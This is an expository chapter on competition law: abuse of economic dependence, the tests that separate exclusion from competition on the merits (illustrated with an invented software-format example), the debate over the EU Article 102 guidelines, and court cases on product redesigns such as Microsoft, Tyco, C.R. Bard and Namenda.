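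In 2020 the French competition authority fined Apple €1.1 billion, partly for abusing the dependence of independent shops that specialised in its products. Apple's contracts required these shops to sell almost nothing else and barred their owners from opening shops devoted to a rival brand during the contract and for six months afterwards. The authority found that Apple had left the shops short of new products while its own stores had them in stock. The Paris Court of Appeal reduced the total fine to about €372 million in 2022.

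Italy's competition authority fined the postal company Poste Italiane more than €11 million in 2021 over its treatment of Soluzioni, a small company that delivered mail for it in Naples. The authority found that Poste had imposed terms that made it very hard for Soluzioni to work for anyone else. Italy has since changed its law to presume that businesses using a digital platform are dependent on it if the platform plays a decisive role in reaching customers. The platform has to prove otherwise.

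In Japan the equivalent offence is abuse of a superior bargaining position. The Japan Fair Trade Commission applied it in 2009 to the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan, which had pressed its franchisees not to discount food that was about to expire. The franchisees had to throw away the unsold food and bear most of the cost. They had signed fifteen-year contracts and could not simply join a rival chain when they left, so it was hard for them to refuse.

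Apple, Poste and Seven-Eleven had used their contracts to take alternatives away from their partners. These deliberately created switching costs made the cases easier than one in which a business has simply come to rely on a good supplier. French authorities also consider whether the weaker business became dependent through its own commercial choices, much as American courts ask whether customers knew what they were buying.

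The Belgian definition, in force since 2020, deals most directly with switching costs because it mentions both time and cost. Suppose a Belgian manufacturer needs two years to replace its server software, and its supplier doubles the price with six months' notice. The supplier may have too little of the market to be dominant, but the manufacturer would have a good argument that it was dependent, because an alternative that takes two years to install is hardly available within a reasonable time. The manufacturer would still have to show that the price rise was an abuse and could affect competition in Belgium.

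### Protecting competition or protecting bargainers

Critics object that these laws protect weak bargainers instead of competition. A supermarket that forces a dependent supplier to lower its prices may pass the savings on to shoppers, and a court that protects the supplier may keep prices up. Nearly every long business relationship leaves one side with more to lose, so the laws could turn ordinary contract disputes into competition cases. Klein's criticism of the Kodak ruling is stronger here, because the plaintiffs in Kodak at least had to show monopoly power over parts.

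The Japan Fair Trade Commission argues in its guidelines that the abuse does affect competition. A business that has to accept bad terms is at a disadvantage against its own rivals, while the firm that imposed them gains an advantage over competitors that treat their partners fairly. Contract law is also a poor remedy for a business that depends on its supplier, because the supplier may cut it off if it sues. A public authority can investigate without making one customer take that risk.

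This reply is convincing when a firm uses the same terms against hundreds of partners, as Seven-Eleven did. It is much weaker when one supplier overcharges one customer whose rivals hardly notice. France and Belgium partly meet the objection by requiring a possible effect on competition, but the German rule remains more open to it. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how national authorities enforce the EU competition rules, allows member states to have stricter laws on the conduct of a single firm, including laws that protect economically dependent businesses.

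Most of these laws protect only businesses, though Japan is a partial exception. In 2019 its Fair Trade Commission extended the idea of a superior bargaining position to digital platforms that collect personal data from consumers. A platform can have such a position if consumers have no alternative service, or if they have one but would find it difficult in practice to stop using the platform.

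## The tests that separate exclusion from competition on the merits

Dominance is lawful, so a court that has found it still has to decide whether the firm abused it. This is hard because rivals usually lose customers when a firm grows, whether the firm offered a better product or stopped buyers from reaching the rivals' products. Courts and economists have developed five main tests for telling the two apart, which do not always give the same result. An invented example makes them easier to compare.

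Suppose a company called Folio sells document software to 8 million users, who make up 80% of the market and pay €100 a year each. Its largest rival, Inkwell, has 1 million users. It costs each company €60 a year to serve a user. Folio then releases a version with a new file format.

- Large documents open twice as fast. The format costs €10 million to develop and brings in €15 million of extra profit from people who choose Folio for its speed.
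- The new version can no longer save files in the old format, which every rival program can read. Keeping that option would have cost Folio €2 million a year.
- Inkwell's program garbles the new files. Inkwell needs a year and €12 million to fix this, and until then the garbled files cost a typical Inkwell user €50 in extra work.
- Folio raises its price to €105 the following year, and hardly anyone leaves.
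- In an internal email, a Folio manager wrote that dropping the old format would stop people drifting to Inkwell.

### The American sequence

Once the plaintiff has proved monopoly power, American courts often follow a sequence of steps that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out in United States v. Microsoft (2001), a case about how Microsoft had protected its Windows monopoly.

1. The plaintiff must show that the conduct harmed competition and thereby consumers. Harm to a rival is not enough.
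2. The firm may then offer a justification, for example that the conduct made its product better or cheaper. The reason must be genuine, not a pretext.
3. The plaintiff may rebut that justification.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must show that the harm outweighs the benefit.

The judges in the Microsoft case rarely had to weigh harm against benefit, because they resolved most of the disputed acts at an earlier step. They also accepted proof that the conduct reasonably appeared capable of contributing significantly to keeping the monopoly, and did not require the government to reconstruct the market as it would have been without that conduct. A stricter rule would have let a firm escape liability by eliminating a rival so early that nobody could say what the rival would have become.

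Intent plays a minor part. The Folio manager's email may help an American court predict how the change will affect competition, but it does not make the change unlawful.

In a case against Folio, the government would point to the garbled files and the higher price. Folio would reply that its customers like the faster format. The government could accept this but object that Folio could have added the faster format without removing the old one. The only justification left for the removal would be a saving of €2 million a year, while the price rise costs Folio's users €40 million. If the government can show that the removal made the price rise possible, it has a good case. It could still lose, because the Microsoft court also told judges to be very sceptical of claims that a firm harmed competition by redesigning its own product.

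### The two European conditions

The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* describes the guidelines of 3 September 2026 as the Commission's first on exclusionary abuses. They replace a 2009 paper that only set out which cases the Commission would pursue first. Under the guidelines, conduct distorts competition if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding rivals. The Commission normally has to prove both.

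Competition on the merits may lawfully drive less efficient rivals out of business. The European Commission gives no formula for deciding when a firm has departed from it. All the circumstances count, but three kinds of conduct are strong signs of a departure:

- giving misleading information, particularly to public authorities;
- misusing lawsuits or regulatory procedures to keep competitors out;
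- breaking other laws, such as those on data protection, in a way that affects price, choice, quality or innovation.

In an example of the first, the drug company AstraZeneca misled patent offices to extend the protection of its ulcer drug Losec.

Another important sign of exclusion is that the conduct relies on means that come with dominance. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, discussed this in a 2022 case about the Italian electricity group Enel. Italy's competition authority had objected that Enel used the contact details of customers in its old protected market to sell them new contracts. A rival as efficient as Enel could lack these details because it had never had a protected market.

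Folio's decision has something in common with this. If Inkwell made its files unreadable to everyone else, it would mostly cut off its own users, who need to exchange documents with the other 90% of the market. The same step helps Folio only because it already has 80% of the market. Folio therefore could not defend itself by showing that small software companies change their formats all the time. The Commission says a dominant firm may have to refrain from practices that are open to others.

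Two further signs are that the firm prevents customers from choosing products on their merits and that it favors its own products over competitors'. For example, people who stay with Folio because Inkwell garbles their colleagues' files are not really choosing it on its merits.

Under the guidelines, evidence that a firm meant to restrict competition helps to show that it departed from the merits, but proof that it meant to compete fairly does not clear it. Abuse is an objective concept, so good intentions do not undo the harm. A plan to exclude a rival is useful evidence because the people who made it know the market well and expected it to work. The Folio email would therefore help the Commission, while an email praising the speed of the new format would do little for Folio. But managers who are competing fairly also write about taking a rival's customers, so an email is much more useful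 if it explains how the firm expects to keep those customers.

The other condition, capability to exclude, is fairly easy to meet. The effects must be more than hypothetical, but they need not reach a minimum size, and the European Commission need not show that they have occurred or that the conduct was profitable. A firm cannot defend itself by showing that the rest of the market still has room for a few competitors. The conduct need only make exclusion more likely, and need not be its sole cause. Inkwell's continued growth after the format change would be some evidence in Folio's favour, but Folio would have to show that Inkwell grew because the change could not exclude it, since Inkwell might have grown for another reason, such as a boom in the whole market.

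How much evidence the Commission needs depends on the conduct. If a dominant firm makes customers buy only from it, the Commission presumes that this distorts competition, and the firm has to rebut that. The Commission makes no such presumption about a new file format. Improving a product generally counts as competition on the merits, though the guidelines say an improvement is not sufficient by itself. Folio would probably meet both conditions because it removed the old format, not because it introduced the new one. If a court instead saw the case as a refusal to share something Folio had developed only for its own use, stricter conditions would apply.

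### Justifying the conduct

A firm can offer two kinds of objective justification. The firm bears the burden of proof, partly because it is best placed to know its own reasons.

To establish objective necessity as a defence, the firm must show that it needed the conduct to achieve a legitimate aim and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. It might have been protecting the security of its service, refusing an abnormally large order or selling off obsolete stock below cost. Public aims such as health and safety can also count, but a dominant firm may not take on the regulator's role. Hilti, which made nail guns, argued that it had to keep other companies' nails out of them because those nails were unsafe. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in 1991, ruling that it is not a dominant firm's job to remove products from the market because it considers them dangerous or inferior.

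The European Commission says a firm using the efficiency defence must prove that its conduct brought real benefits, that these counteract the harm to competition and consumers, that the conduct was necessary to achieve them, and that it did not remove all or most of the competition. The firm need not have intended the benefits, but they must follow fairly directly from the conduct. So Folio could not defend its conduct by arguing that weaker competition raises its profits and that higher profits pay for research.

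Folio's faster format would count as a real benefit, but its defence would probably fail on necessity, since it could have kept the old format as an option for €2 million a year. Evidence that the old format was a security risk could strengthen the defence, especially if Folio's engineers had documented the risk before the company decided to drop the format.

### The equally efficient competitor

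Under the third test, the court considers whether the conduct could exclude a hypothetical competitor that is as efficient as the firm but lacks its dominant position. If the conduct would drive out only less efficient rivals, it may be ordinary competition.

To test prices, the authority compares the dominant firm's prices with that firm's own costs. If Folio cut its price to €55, a rival with the same costs of €60 would lose €5 on every user it kept by matching the offer. If Folio charged €65, the same rival could match it and still make a profit. A rival with costs of €70 would lose money at that price, but the law does not protect it from a more efficient competitor. Because the calculation uses Folio's own figures, Folio can check in advance whether its prices would pass the test.

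The calculation is much less useful for judging other conduct. Folio charges €100 and has costs of €60, so it passes easily. But a rival might have the same costs and an equally good program that garbles Folio's files. The rival's users would lose €50 a year, so to match Folio's €100 offer, the rival could charge no more than €50, which is €10 below its cost. The format change could therefore exclude a rival just as good as Folio for at least a year.

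In practice, nobody knows that the garbled files cost €50. The European Commission considers quality and choice so hard to quantify reliably that it would use a price-cost test for non-price conduct only in exceptional circumstances, although it must examine one that the firm submits. In *The European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses*, Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2024) similarly find the test informative about predatory pricing, where a firm sells below cost to weaken rivals, but not about exclusive dealing. They also know of no sensible way to apply the equally efficient competitor principle to refusals to supply or to tying, the practice at issue in the Kodak case.

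The principle is also flawed because a dominant firm's conduct can be what makes its rivals less efficient. Inkwell might have higher costs than Folio only because it is small, and it might be small because Folio's conduct keeps customers away. A court that protected only equally efficient rivals would then reward Folio for keeping Inkwell inefficient. The guidelines therefore set the principle aside where network effects, access to data or high barriers to entry are decisive, because even a less efficient rival can help keep prices down. Akman and colleagues accept that excluding such a rival can harm consumers, but they would still treat all above-cost pricing as lawful, because a dominant firm that had to guess its rivals' costs might be afraid to cut prices.

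### Profit sacrifice and "no economic sense"

Under the profit-sacrifice test, the challenger has to show that the firm earned less than it could have, and that this was worthwhile only because the firm expected weaker competition later. Predatory pricing is the standard example. In the United States, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must also show that the firm was likely to recover its losses, but the European Commission considers recovery irrelevant.

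Sacrifice by itself is poor evidence, because every firm that pays for research gives up profit now in the hope of more later. The "no economic sense" test corrects for this by leaving out whatever the firm gains from weaker competition. Let C be what the conduct costs the firm, G what it would gain even if its rivals were unharmed, and E the extra gain from excluding them. The conduct makes no economic sense apart from exclusion if:

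G < C < G + E

For Folio's new format, G is €15 million and C is €10 million, so the format was worth developing whatever happened to Inkwell. Removing the old format also passes the test, because it cost Folio nothing and saved €2 million a year. E may be as large as €40 million a year, but it doesn't affect the result when G is greater than C.

Firms like the test because they can apply it using their own accounts and it rarely rules out useful conduct. Its weakness is that a firm can exclude rivals while sacrificing little or no profit. AstraZeneca did not have to sacrifice much to mislead a patent office, and Akman and colleagues point out that exclusive contracts can let a dominant firm exclude rivals without giving up any profit. A firm that wants to remove an export function can nearly always find a small saving in maintenance costs to justify it.

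Under EU law, conduct that makes no economic sense is unlawful almost automatically, but conduct that does make sense may still be an abuse. The guidelines describe the first kind as harmful to competition "by its very nature". Intel, for example, paid computer makers to delay or cancel products that used a rival's chips. Lithuania's state railway tore up 19 kilometres of track that a Latvian competitor would have needed to serve one of the state railway's largest customers. The category also includes some conduct that less obviously lacks an economic purpose, such as when a sports body that both regulates and sells competitions gives itself unlimited power to shut out competing organisers.

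Once the European Commission has established that conduct belongs in this category, it need not show separately that the conduct could exclude anyone. The firm can dispute the classification. The EU courts have not decided whether the firm can also avoid liability by proving that the conduct was incapable of excluding rivals in the particular case. The Commission thinks such an argument could succeed only in very exceptional cases and that a justification is also very unlikely to succeed.

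Folio's decision to remove the old format would probably fall outside this category because it saved €2 million. If the removal had instead cost Folio €3 million and helped no user, the company would face a serious risk of liability.

### Raising rivals' costs

In a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can exclude rivals by making their business more expensive. Unlike selling below cost, which brings immediate losses that the firm may never recover, this strategy can be profitable at once, and the rivals need not even leave the market. They have to charge more or sell less, which allows the firm to raise its own price.

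Salop and the lawyer Thomas Krattenmaker turned this into a legal test in 1986. The challenger has to show that the conduct significantly raised rivals' costs and gave the firm power over price. The case fails if rivals can easily get around the obstacle, or if enough other competitors are unaffected to keep prices down. A firm can also defend itself by showing that the conduct made it so much more efficient that consumers gained overall.

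Folio does badly on this test. Repairing the garbled files costs Inkwell €12 million, or €12 per user, a fifth of what it normally spends on each user in a year. Folio then charged €5 more and kept its customers.

But suppose Folio had instead added an excellent translation feature, which Inkwell needed €12 million to match, and had charged €5 more for it. Competition law is supposed to encourage this kind of rivalry, yet Inkwell's costs and Folio's price would rise by the same amounts as before, so the two elements of the test do not distinguish between the cases. A court has to find the difference in what users received. They gained a translation feature in one case and nothing from the removal of the old format in the other.

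### Where the tests disagree

| Test | What matters most in Folio's case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| American sequence | Speed justifies the new format but not the removal of the old one | New format lawful; removal probably unlawful |
| Two European conditions | The removal helps Folio only because it is dominant, and Folio could have avoided it cheaply | Removal probably an abuse |
| Equally efficient competitor | Folio's price is above cost, but an equally good rival would have to charge €50 | Passes on price; fails if the garbled files count |
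| No economic sense | The new format and the removal both pay for themselves without exclusion | Lawful |
| Raising rivals' costs | Inkwell spends €12 more per user and Folio charges €5 more | Unlawful, unless users gain more than they lose |

The tests differ most in how they treat Folio's €2 million saving. Under the "no economic sense" test, which is based only on Folio's own accounts, the saving is a complete defence. Under the American and European tests, a court can compare it with €40 million in higher prices. People who worry more about punishing useful innovation than about entrenched monopolies will prefer the "no economic sense" test.

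Much also depends on whether a court treats the new format and the removal of the old one as one decision or two. If it treats them as one, the speed of the new format helps justify both. Folio's lawyers would therefore argue that the change was a single redesign, while Inkwell's would argue that it was a useful improvement with an unnecessary restriction attached.

Suppose Folio proves that it could not have offered the faster format without dropping the old one. A court would then have to weigh the extra speed against the €40 million that users pay in higher prices. If experts can only estimate that the speed is worth between €30 million and €60 million a year, a plaintiff in the United States will probably lose, because it cannot prove that the harm outweighs the benefit. On the same facts, Folio will probably lose in Europe, because there it has to prove that the benefit makes up for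 the harm.

### The dispute over the guidelines

Since the Commission published draft guidelines in August 2024, lawyers and economists have argued about how demanding the European test should be. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) explains that the draft presumed exclusionary effects for five kinds of practice, including exclusive dealing, predatory pricing and some forms of tying. A firm accused of one of these practices would have had to prove that its conduct could not exclude anyone.

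ERT (2025), which represents the heads of large European companies, objected that these presumptions were purely formalistic and went well beyond the case law. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The draft Article 102 guidelines* (2024) accused the Commission of retreating from the study of actual effects and thereby making its policy less coherent and predictable.

The critique by Akman and colleagues deserves more weight than most because they were not simply asking for weaker enforcement. One of them, Motta, had been the Commission's chief competition economist, although Akman had once written an article that Google commissioned. They supported a presumption against exclusive dealing, which economic research often finds harmful, but opposed one against tying, which can save customers trouble and is often how products gain new features. They also thought the draft left the Commission too much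 discretion, mainly because "competition on the merits" was so vague. They found three definitions of it in the Enel judgment alone. One resembles the "no economic sense" test, another relies on the equally efficient competitor, and the third depends on whether consumers benefit. They wanted the Commission to adopt consumer harm as the standard and to explain in every case how the conduct would cause it.

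The Commission had reasons for wanting a lower bar. Geradin and Huijts (2024) write in *Abuse of dominance* that it adopted a more economic approach in 2008 and later warned against applying it too rigidly. Its officials argued in 2023 that a heavier burden of proof could let harmful conduct go unpunished. The Commission also says in the guidelines that network effects increasingly allow one firm to take a whole market, which makes vigorous enforcement more important. It also wants firms to be able to judge their own conduct in advance, and Commissioner Teresa Ribera promised "clarity and predictability", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU guidelines reshape battlefield for monopolies and fair competition* (2026). The Commission has some academic support from Maggiolino (2023), who argues in *The Value of Liability Tests in Abuses of Dominance* that it may legitimately depart from the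 courts' fixed tests on occasion.

The Commission made some concessions in the final text. It dropped most of the general presumptions but kept the one against exclusive dealing. It included a short paragraph on explaining how conduct causes harm, and more detail on how firms can defend themselves. White & Case also note that a firm with less than 40% of the market will now usually not count as dominant. But the Commission did not define a departure from competition on the merits as conduct that harms consumers, and it still does not have to prove direct harm to them.

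Freshfields' *European Commission’s new Guidelines for assessing exclusionary abuses of dominance* (2026) describes the Commission's reading of the case law as highly selective, particularly on equally efficient competitors. The law firm doubts that playing down the equally efficient competitor principle will save the Commission much time, since companies will submit evidence on it anyway and the Commission will have to respond.

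In *Competing Too Well*, Abbott (2026) objects that the Commission can avoid numerical analysis exactly where benefits and harms are hardest to measure. Abbott also thinks that the category of conduct harmful by its very nature works much like a presumption of illegality, whatever the Commission calls it. This is hard to dispute, because the Commission expects firms to escape it only rarely. But the examples of such conduct are mostly extreme, and few people would object to a ban on paying customers to delay a rival's products.

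Abbott argues more broadly that mistaken enforcement does unseen harm, because nobody can count the products that dominant firms never launch for fear of a fine. That is true, but it also applies to the products that excluded rivals never launch. In Folio's case, a ban on the new format would deprive millions of people of a faster program, while a ban on removing the old one would cost Folio €2 million a year. The risk of discouraging innovation therefore depends heavily on what the authority forbids.

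## Products designed to be hard to remove or replace

Folio's case may depend on whether a redesign is one decision or several, a question that has also mattered in disputes over real products. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001). Microsoft had built its web browser, Internet Explorer, so deeply into Windows that computer makers could not remove it. The trial judge condemned this integration broadly, but the appeals court ruled separately on three design choices and cleared Microsoft of one of them.

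### Why a browser threatened Windows

In the 1990s most people would use an operating system only if it already had a wide range of programs, and developers wrote for Windows because that was where the users were. A browser could break this circle if developers wrote programs that relied on its functions instead of those in Windows, because those programs would run on any computer with that browser. People could then choose an operating system on quality and price alone. Netscape Navigator, the leading browser, needed many users to attract such developers, so anything that reduced its use helped protect Windows.

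Computer makers could install a browser on each machine before selling it, which was one of the two cheapest ways to reach new users. Few makers wanted to install two browsers. Novices who saw two icons might call the support line to ask which to use, and the maker had to test every program it installed and train staff to answer questions about it. If makers could have removed Internet Explorer, some might have installed Navigator alone. Microsoft's licences already prohibited them from deleting the Internet Explorer icon, but the company's executives doubted that this would be enough. In late 1995 or early 1996, they set out to bind the browser to Windows by technical means.

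### Three ways to keep Internet Explorer in place

Windows 95 let users delete Internet Explorer with its Add/Remove Programs tool. In Windows 98, Microsoft left the browser out of the tool. This discouraged computer makers from offering a rival browser, but did not make Internet Explorer more attractive. Microsoft gave no justification for the omission, and the court held it unlawful.

Microsoft also put browser code in the same files as code that Windows needed to run, so deleting those files would cripple the operating system. Microsoft denied mixing the code, and its expert testified that the browser and Windows relied on the same code, not on separate code in a shared file. Two government experts disagreed, and one of Microsoft's own documents labelled some functions in a shared file as belonging only to Internet Explorer. The appeals court accepted the trial judge's finding that Microsoft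 had mixed the code. Microsoft lost on this choice too, because it praised the benefits of integration only in general terms, never specified or proved them, and did not argue that mixing the code achieved any.

The third choice was to have Windows 98 open Internet Explorer in some situations even when the user had made Navigator the default browser. The D.C. Circuit agreed that this harmed competition, but this time Microsoft had an explanation. It said that the override affected only a few of the nearly 30 ways of reaching the internet from Windows. The Windows help system and update feature used a Microsoft technology that Navigator did not support. People who went online from a folder window were meant to move from their own files to the web in the same window, which opening Navigator would have prevented.

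The government had to rebut these reasons and show that the harm outweighed them. It appears to have done neither at trial, and it did not respond to them on appeal. Microsoft was therefore not held liable for the override.

This result is odd from a user's point of view, because the override disregarded a choice the user had expressly made, which seems more intrusive than a missing entry in a list of programs. But the court found only that nobody had answered Microsoft's reasons, not that the override was good for users. The government could have asked, for example, why people who opened the web from a folder could not decide for themselves whether to stay in the same window.

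### Incompatible Java and deceptive Java

Java, a set of technologies from Sun Microsystems, threatened Windows in much the same way as Navigator did. A Java program could run on any operating system that had a Java virtual machine, software that translates the program into instructions for that system. Microsoft wrote its own virtual machine for Windows. It ran Java programs faster than Sun's did, but programs designed for one did not work with the other.

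The trial judge held that Microsoft had broken the law by developing and promoting this version. The appeals court reversed that ruling because a monopolist may develop a product that is incompatible with its rivals', and this one gave users a real gain in speed.

Microsoft lost, however, over the tools it gave developers for writing Java programs. The tools included instructions that only Microsoft's version of Java could run properly. Many developers had chosen Java so their programs would run everywhere, but when they used these tools, they unwittingly wrote programs that ran only on Windows. Microsoft had publicly committed to cooperating with Sun, and it denied to a reporter that it was fragmenting Java. Shortly afterwards, someone at Microsoft wrote in an internal email that the company should "quietly grow" its share and assume that developers would not realise what they were building.

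The court objected only to the deception, not to the tools' incompatibility. Developers who knew that Microsoft's tools would tie them to Windows could decide whether the extra speed was worth it. Those who did not know discovered the switching cost only after they had written their programs, which put them in the position of the buyer in the two-purchase model whose supplier raises the switching cost after the first sale.

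### Why courts hesitate to judge design

Companies in competitive markets often change their products, sometimes in ways that make them incompatible with rivals' products. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that punishing a monopolist for doing the same would inevitably deter some innovation, especially where products change quickly. But it added that a monopolist's designs are not automatically lawful.

In *Allied Orthopedic v. Tyco Health Care*, Judge Silverman (2010) took this reluctance further. Tyco sold equipment that measures the oxygen in a patient's blood, using a sensor on the body and a monitor that reads its signal. A patent prevented other companies from making sensors for Tyco's monitors until November 2003. In 2002, Tyco launched a new system, OxiMax, which stored the calibration data on a chip in the sensor instead of in the monitor, so the new monitors could not use the generic sensors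 that rivals were preparing to sell. Generic sensors cost about $6 to $7.50, while Tyco's cost just over $10.

Hospitals sued, arguing that Tyco had redesigned its monitors to keep out generic sensors. The Ninth Circuit upheld a pretrial ruling for Tyco because the new design, OxiMax, had a benefit that the hospitals could not refute. Previously, a hospital that wanted a new type of sensor had to buy new monitors or reprogram its old ones. With OxiMax, each sensor stored its own calibration data.

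The hospitals had some evidence that this benefit was small. A new forehead sensor was no more accurate than earlier ones, and doctors had found little use for two features that the chip made possible. Silverman considered this irrelevant because the design made it easier to introduce better sensors later, even if Tyco had so far made little use of that advantage. Tyco's patent on the sensor design was also some evidence of an improvement, though not conclusive.

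Once a court has found that a new product is a genuine improvement, the Ninth Circuit does not allow it to weigh that improvement against the harm to competition. The firm is liable only if it also abused its power in some other way when it introduced the product. Silverman argued that judges cannot calculate the right amount of innovation, and that a minor improvement today may lead to a much larger one later. The market can judge a new product's value better than a court can, as long as the firm has not coerced its customers.

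The D.C. Circuit's test, by contrast, ends with such a weighing. Suppose Folio could not have offered its faster file format without dropping the old one, and users valued the speed at only €5 million a year while higher prices cost them €40 million. Folio could lose in the D.C. Circuit but would probably win in the Ninth.

### A change that improved nothing

Evidence that the firm knew its change had no benefit can overcome this reluctance. C.R. Bard made a biopsy gun called the Biopty, which fires a needle into the body to collect a tissue sample. Doctors can reuse the gun but need new needles, and M3 Systems sold needles that fitted it. Bard modified the gun so that M3's needles no longer fitted, and M3 had to supply an adapter.

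In *C.R. Bard, Inc. v. M3 Systems, Inc.* (1998), Bard maintained that it had changed its gun to make it easier to load and unload. But one of its internal documents showed that the change had no effect on how the gun or the needles performed. Another showed that using other companies' needles could not injure the patient or the doctor, so Bard could not easily claim to have acted for safety. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, decided two to one that a jury could reasonably find against Bard on this evidence. Judge Bryson wrote that M3 had to prove that Bard made the change to injure competing needle makers, not to improve the gun.

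The jury had awarded M3 $1.5 million, which the trial judge tripled. The appeals court set the award aside because the evidence did not support the jury's findings that Bard had also defrauded the patent office and brought baseless lawsuits. It sent the case back for a new decision on the damages M3 could recover for the redesign alone.

In *C.R. Bard, Inc. v. M3 Systems, Inc.* (1998), Bard had redesigned a patented gun to keep competitors from selling needles for it, which were by then unpatented. The case is a weaker precedent than it looks. Bard never challenged the jury instructions, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether they stated the law correctly. According to a separate opinion in the Federal Circuit's later order in the case, broader questions about patents and antitrust law were not before the court either.

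Bard and Tyco both wrote that they hoped to keep rival accessories out. Tyco's documents did little to weaken its case, because they also showed that it expected customers to value the new system. Silverman explained that wanting to hurt competitors through a genuine improvement is not enough for liability. An internal document matters much more if it shows that the designers knew the new version was no better than the old one.

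### Persuading customers and compelling them

A firm can also misuse a genuine improvement by withdrawing the product it replaces. A court raised this possibility in 1979, in a case that the camera maker Berkey Photo brought against Kodak over a new film that fitted only a new Kodak camera. Kodak won because it had not coerced anyone, but the court warned that the situation might have been completely different if Kodak had stopped making film for older cameras.

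The Second Circuit considered such a withdrawal in *State of New York v. Actavis* (2015). Actavis and its subsidiary Forest sold Namenda, a drug for moderate to severe Alzheimer's disease. The original version, taken twice a day, earned about $1.5 billion a year. Generic versions were due in July 2015, and a brand-name drug often loses more than 80% of its market within six months of generics becoming available. Forest also had a newer, once-a-day version with the same active ingredient and patents that ran until 2029.

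American pharmacists can usually replace a brand-name drug with a cheaper generic, and in some states they must. But the generic has to be equivalent, and in nearly every state a generic of the twice-daily drug would not have counted as equivalent to the once-daily one. Pharmacists in those states therefore could not have substituted the generic for patients who had moved to the once-daily drug before July 2015.

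Forest first tried what the parties called a soft switch, promoting the new version heavily and discounting it while keeping the old one available. It expected only 30% of patients to move before the generics arrived. In February 2014 it announced a hard switch, under which it would withdraw the old version that August. Later projections were that 80% to 100% of patients would move. Pharmacists could therefore have supplied a generic to about 70% of patients under the soft switch, but to at most 20% under the hard switch.

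In theory, patients could have gone back to the twice-daily drug once a cheap generic came out. But they would have needed a new prescription, people at this stage of Alzheimer's disease cope badly with changes in routine, and their doctors are reluctant to alter a treatment that works. A company executive told investors that it would be very difficult for the generics to win these patients back. So the company could keep most of its patients for years if the old drug was unavailable for only a few months.

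New York sued in September 2014, and the company suspended the withdrawal. The trial judge ordered it to keep selling the old version until thirty days after the generics arrived, and the Second Circuit upheld the order. This preliminary ruling found that New York was substantially likely to win, not that the company had broken the law. The early order mattered because nearly every Namenda patient would have switched if the ruling had taken as long as the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Microsoft, which came more than six years after the conduct began.

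The Second Circuit held that neither improving a product nor withdrawing one is unlawful by itself, but that doing both is unlawful when it coerces customers instead of persuading them and impedes competition. The court accepted the soft switch because patients and doctors could still compare the two drugs, but rejected the hard switch because no other drug on the market did the same job. Once the court found coercion, it did not matter whether the once-daily version was better.

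The company argued that it was only stopping generic makers from free-riding on its work. The court replied that state laws encourage pharmacists to substitute generics so that patients benefit when a patent expires. The company also said that the withdrawal would increase its return on the new drug, but the judges could see no reason for it to give up sales of its best-selling product except to obstruct the generics. Its chief executive had spoken of trying to "put up barriers or obstacles" to them.

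Tyco had also stopped making its old equipment, and the hospitals argued that this forced them to buy OxiMax. They lost because they had alternatives. A rival, Masimo, sold monitors, and several companies made cheap sensors for the old Tyco monitors that hospitals already owned. Tyco's share of new monitor sales fell from over 60% in 2005 to 35% in 2006, which would have been unlikely if its customers had been unable to switch. The Second Circuit likewise distinguished Namenda from an earlier case in which AstraZeneca had introduced a new drug but left the older ones on sale.

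### The working rule

These courts did not use a single formula, but their rulings fit together roughly as follows.

1. The challenger must show that the design choice protects the firm's monopoly by making rivals' products harder to obtain or use, and not by making the firm's own product more attractive.
2. The firm must then name a benefit that comes from that particular choice, and support it with evidence.
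3. The challenger can still win by proving that the benefit is a pretext, or that the firm deceived its customers or left them no real alternative. Under the D.C. Circuit's test, it can also win by proving that the harm outweighs the benefit.

A benefit can be small and partly in the future, but it has to reach customers. In an older case that Silverman relied on, IBM was free to redesign its computer equipment because the changes improved performance and lowered its costs and prices. Folio's €2 million saving from dropping the old file format looks weaker, since Folio kept the money and raised its price.

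The benefit must also come from the same feature that harms competition. Tyco's new monitors could not read generic sensors because Tyco had moved the calibration data, and that move was the improvement. Microsoft, however, could have offered every advantage of an integrated browser and still listed the browser in Add/Remove Programs. Inkwell could likewise argue that the speed of Folio's new format did not depend on removing the old one. Folio would reply that even a monopolist has no duty to help its rivals when it improves a product, as Silverman held. That reply is stronger against a demand for a new feature than against a complaint about the removal of an existing one.

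The courts disagree more about motive. Bryson made purpose central to *C.R. Bard*, while the D.C. Circuit used evidence of intent only to understand the likely effects of Microsoft's conduct. The difference may be small in practice, because the most damaging documents tend to be about what a change does. For example, a memo in which a company admits that a new part serves no function is useful evidence under either approach.

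### Whether such rulings deter innovation

Judge Newman, who dissented in *C.R. Bard*, called the majority's theory "novel and pernicious". She pointed out that Bard's newer needle could move backwards as well as forwards, which made it easier to retrieve the tissue sample, and that M3 could still compete by supplying an adapter. If a company risks triple damages whenever a redesign inconveniences the makers of accessories, it may decide not to change its product. She cited a leading antitrust treatise, which questions whether anyone could write a workable rule against harmful innovation without discouraging too much useful innovation. She also argued that Bard's patents entitled it to exclude competitors.

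The patent argument is the easiest to answer. Microsoft made a similar claim about its copyrights, and the D.C. Circuit replied that owning a baseball bat does not excuse someone from liability for how he uses it. Newman's worry about accessories is more serious. Nearly every redesign makes something incompatible, and a jury that reads a few aggressive emails may mistake an ordinary improvement for an attempt to shut out rivals. Bryson did not dispute that punishing improvements would be harmful, but he thought the jury had good evidence that Bard's change was not an improvement.

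The other rulings also deprived customers of very little innovation. Microsoft could still develop Internet Explorer, give it away and offer a faster version of Java. Forest could sell its once-daily drug and advertise it as much as it liked, provided that it kept the old one on sale for a few more months. Forest offered no evidence that antitrust scrutiny would meaningfully deter drug research. Allowing such conduct also harms innovation, because Navigator and Java were innovations too.

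The rule may be too easy to satisfy. Bard lost largely because of what its employees had written down, and Microsoft lost on two of its three browser choices because it did not defend them. A better-prepared firm would record a technical reason for each obstacle before building it. Microsoft might have said, for example, that it left Internet Explorer out of Add/Remove Programs to stop people from accidentally deleting something that other software needed. If it had offered some evidence for that, the government would have had to show that the reason was false or too slight to matter, which it failed to do for the default browser.

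## Withholding file formats and technical interfaces

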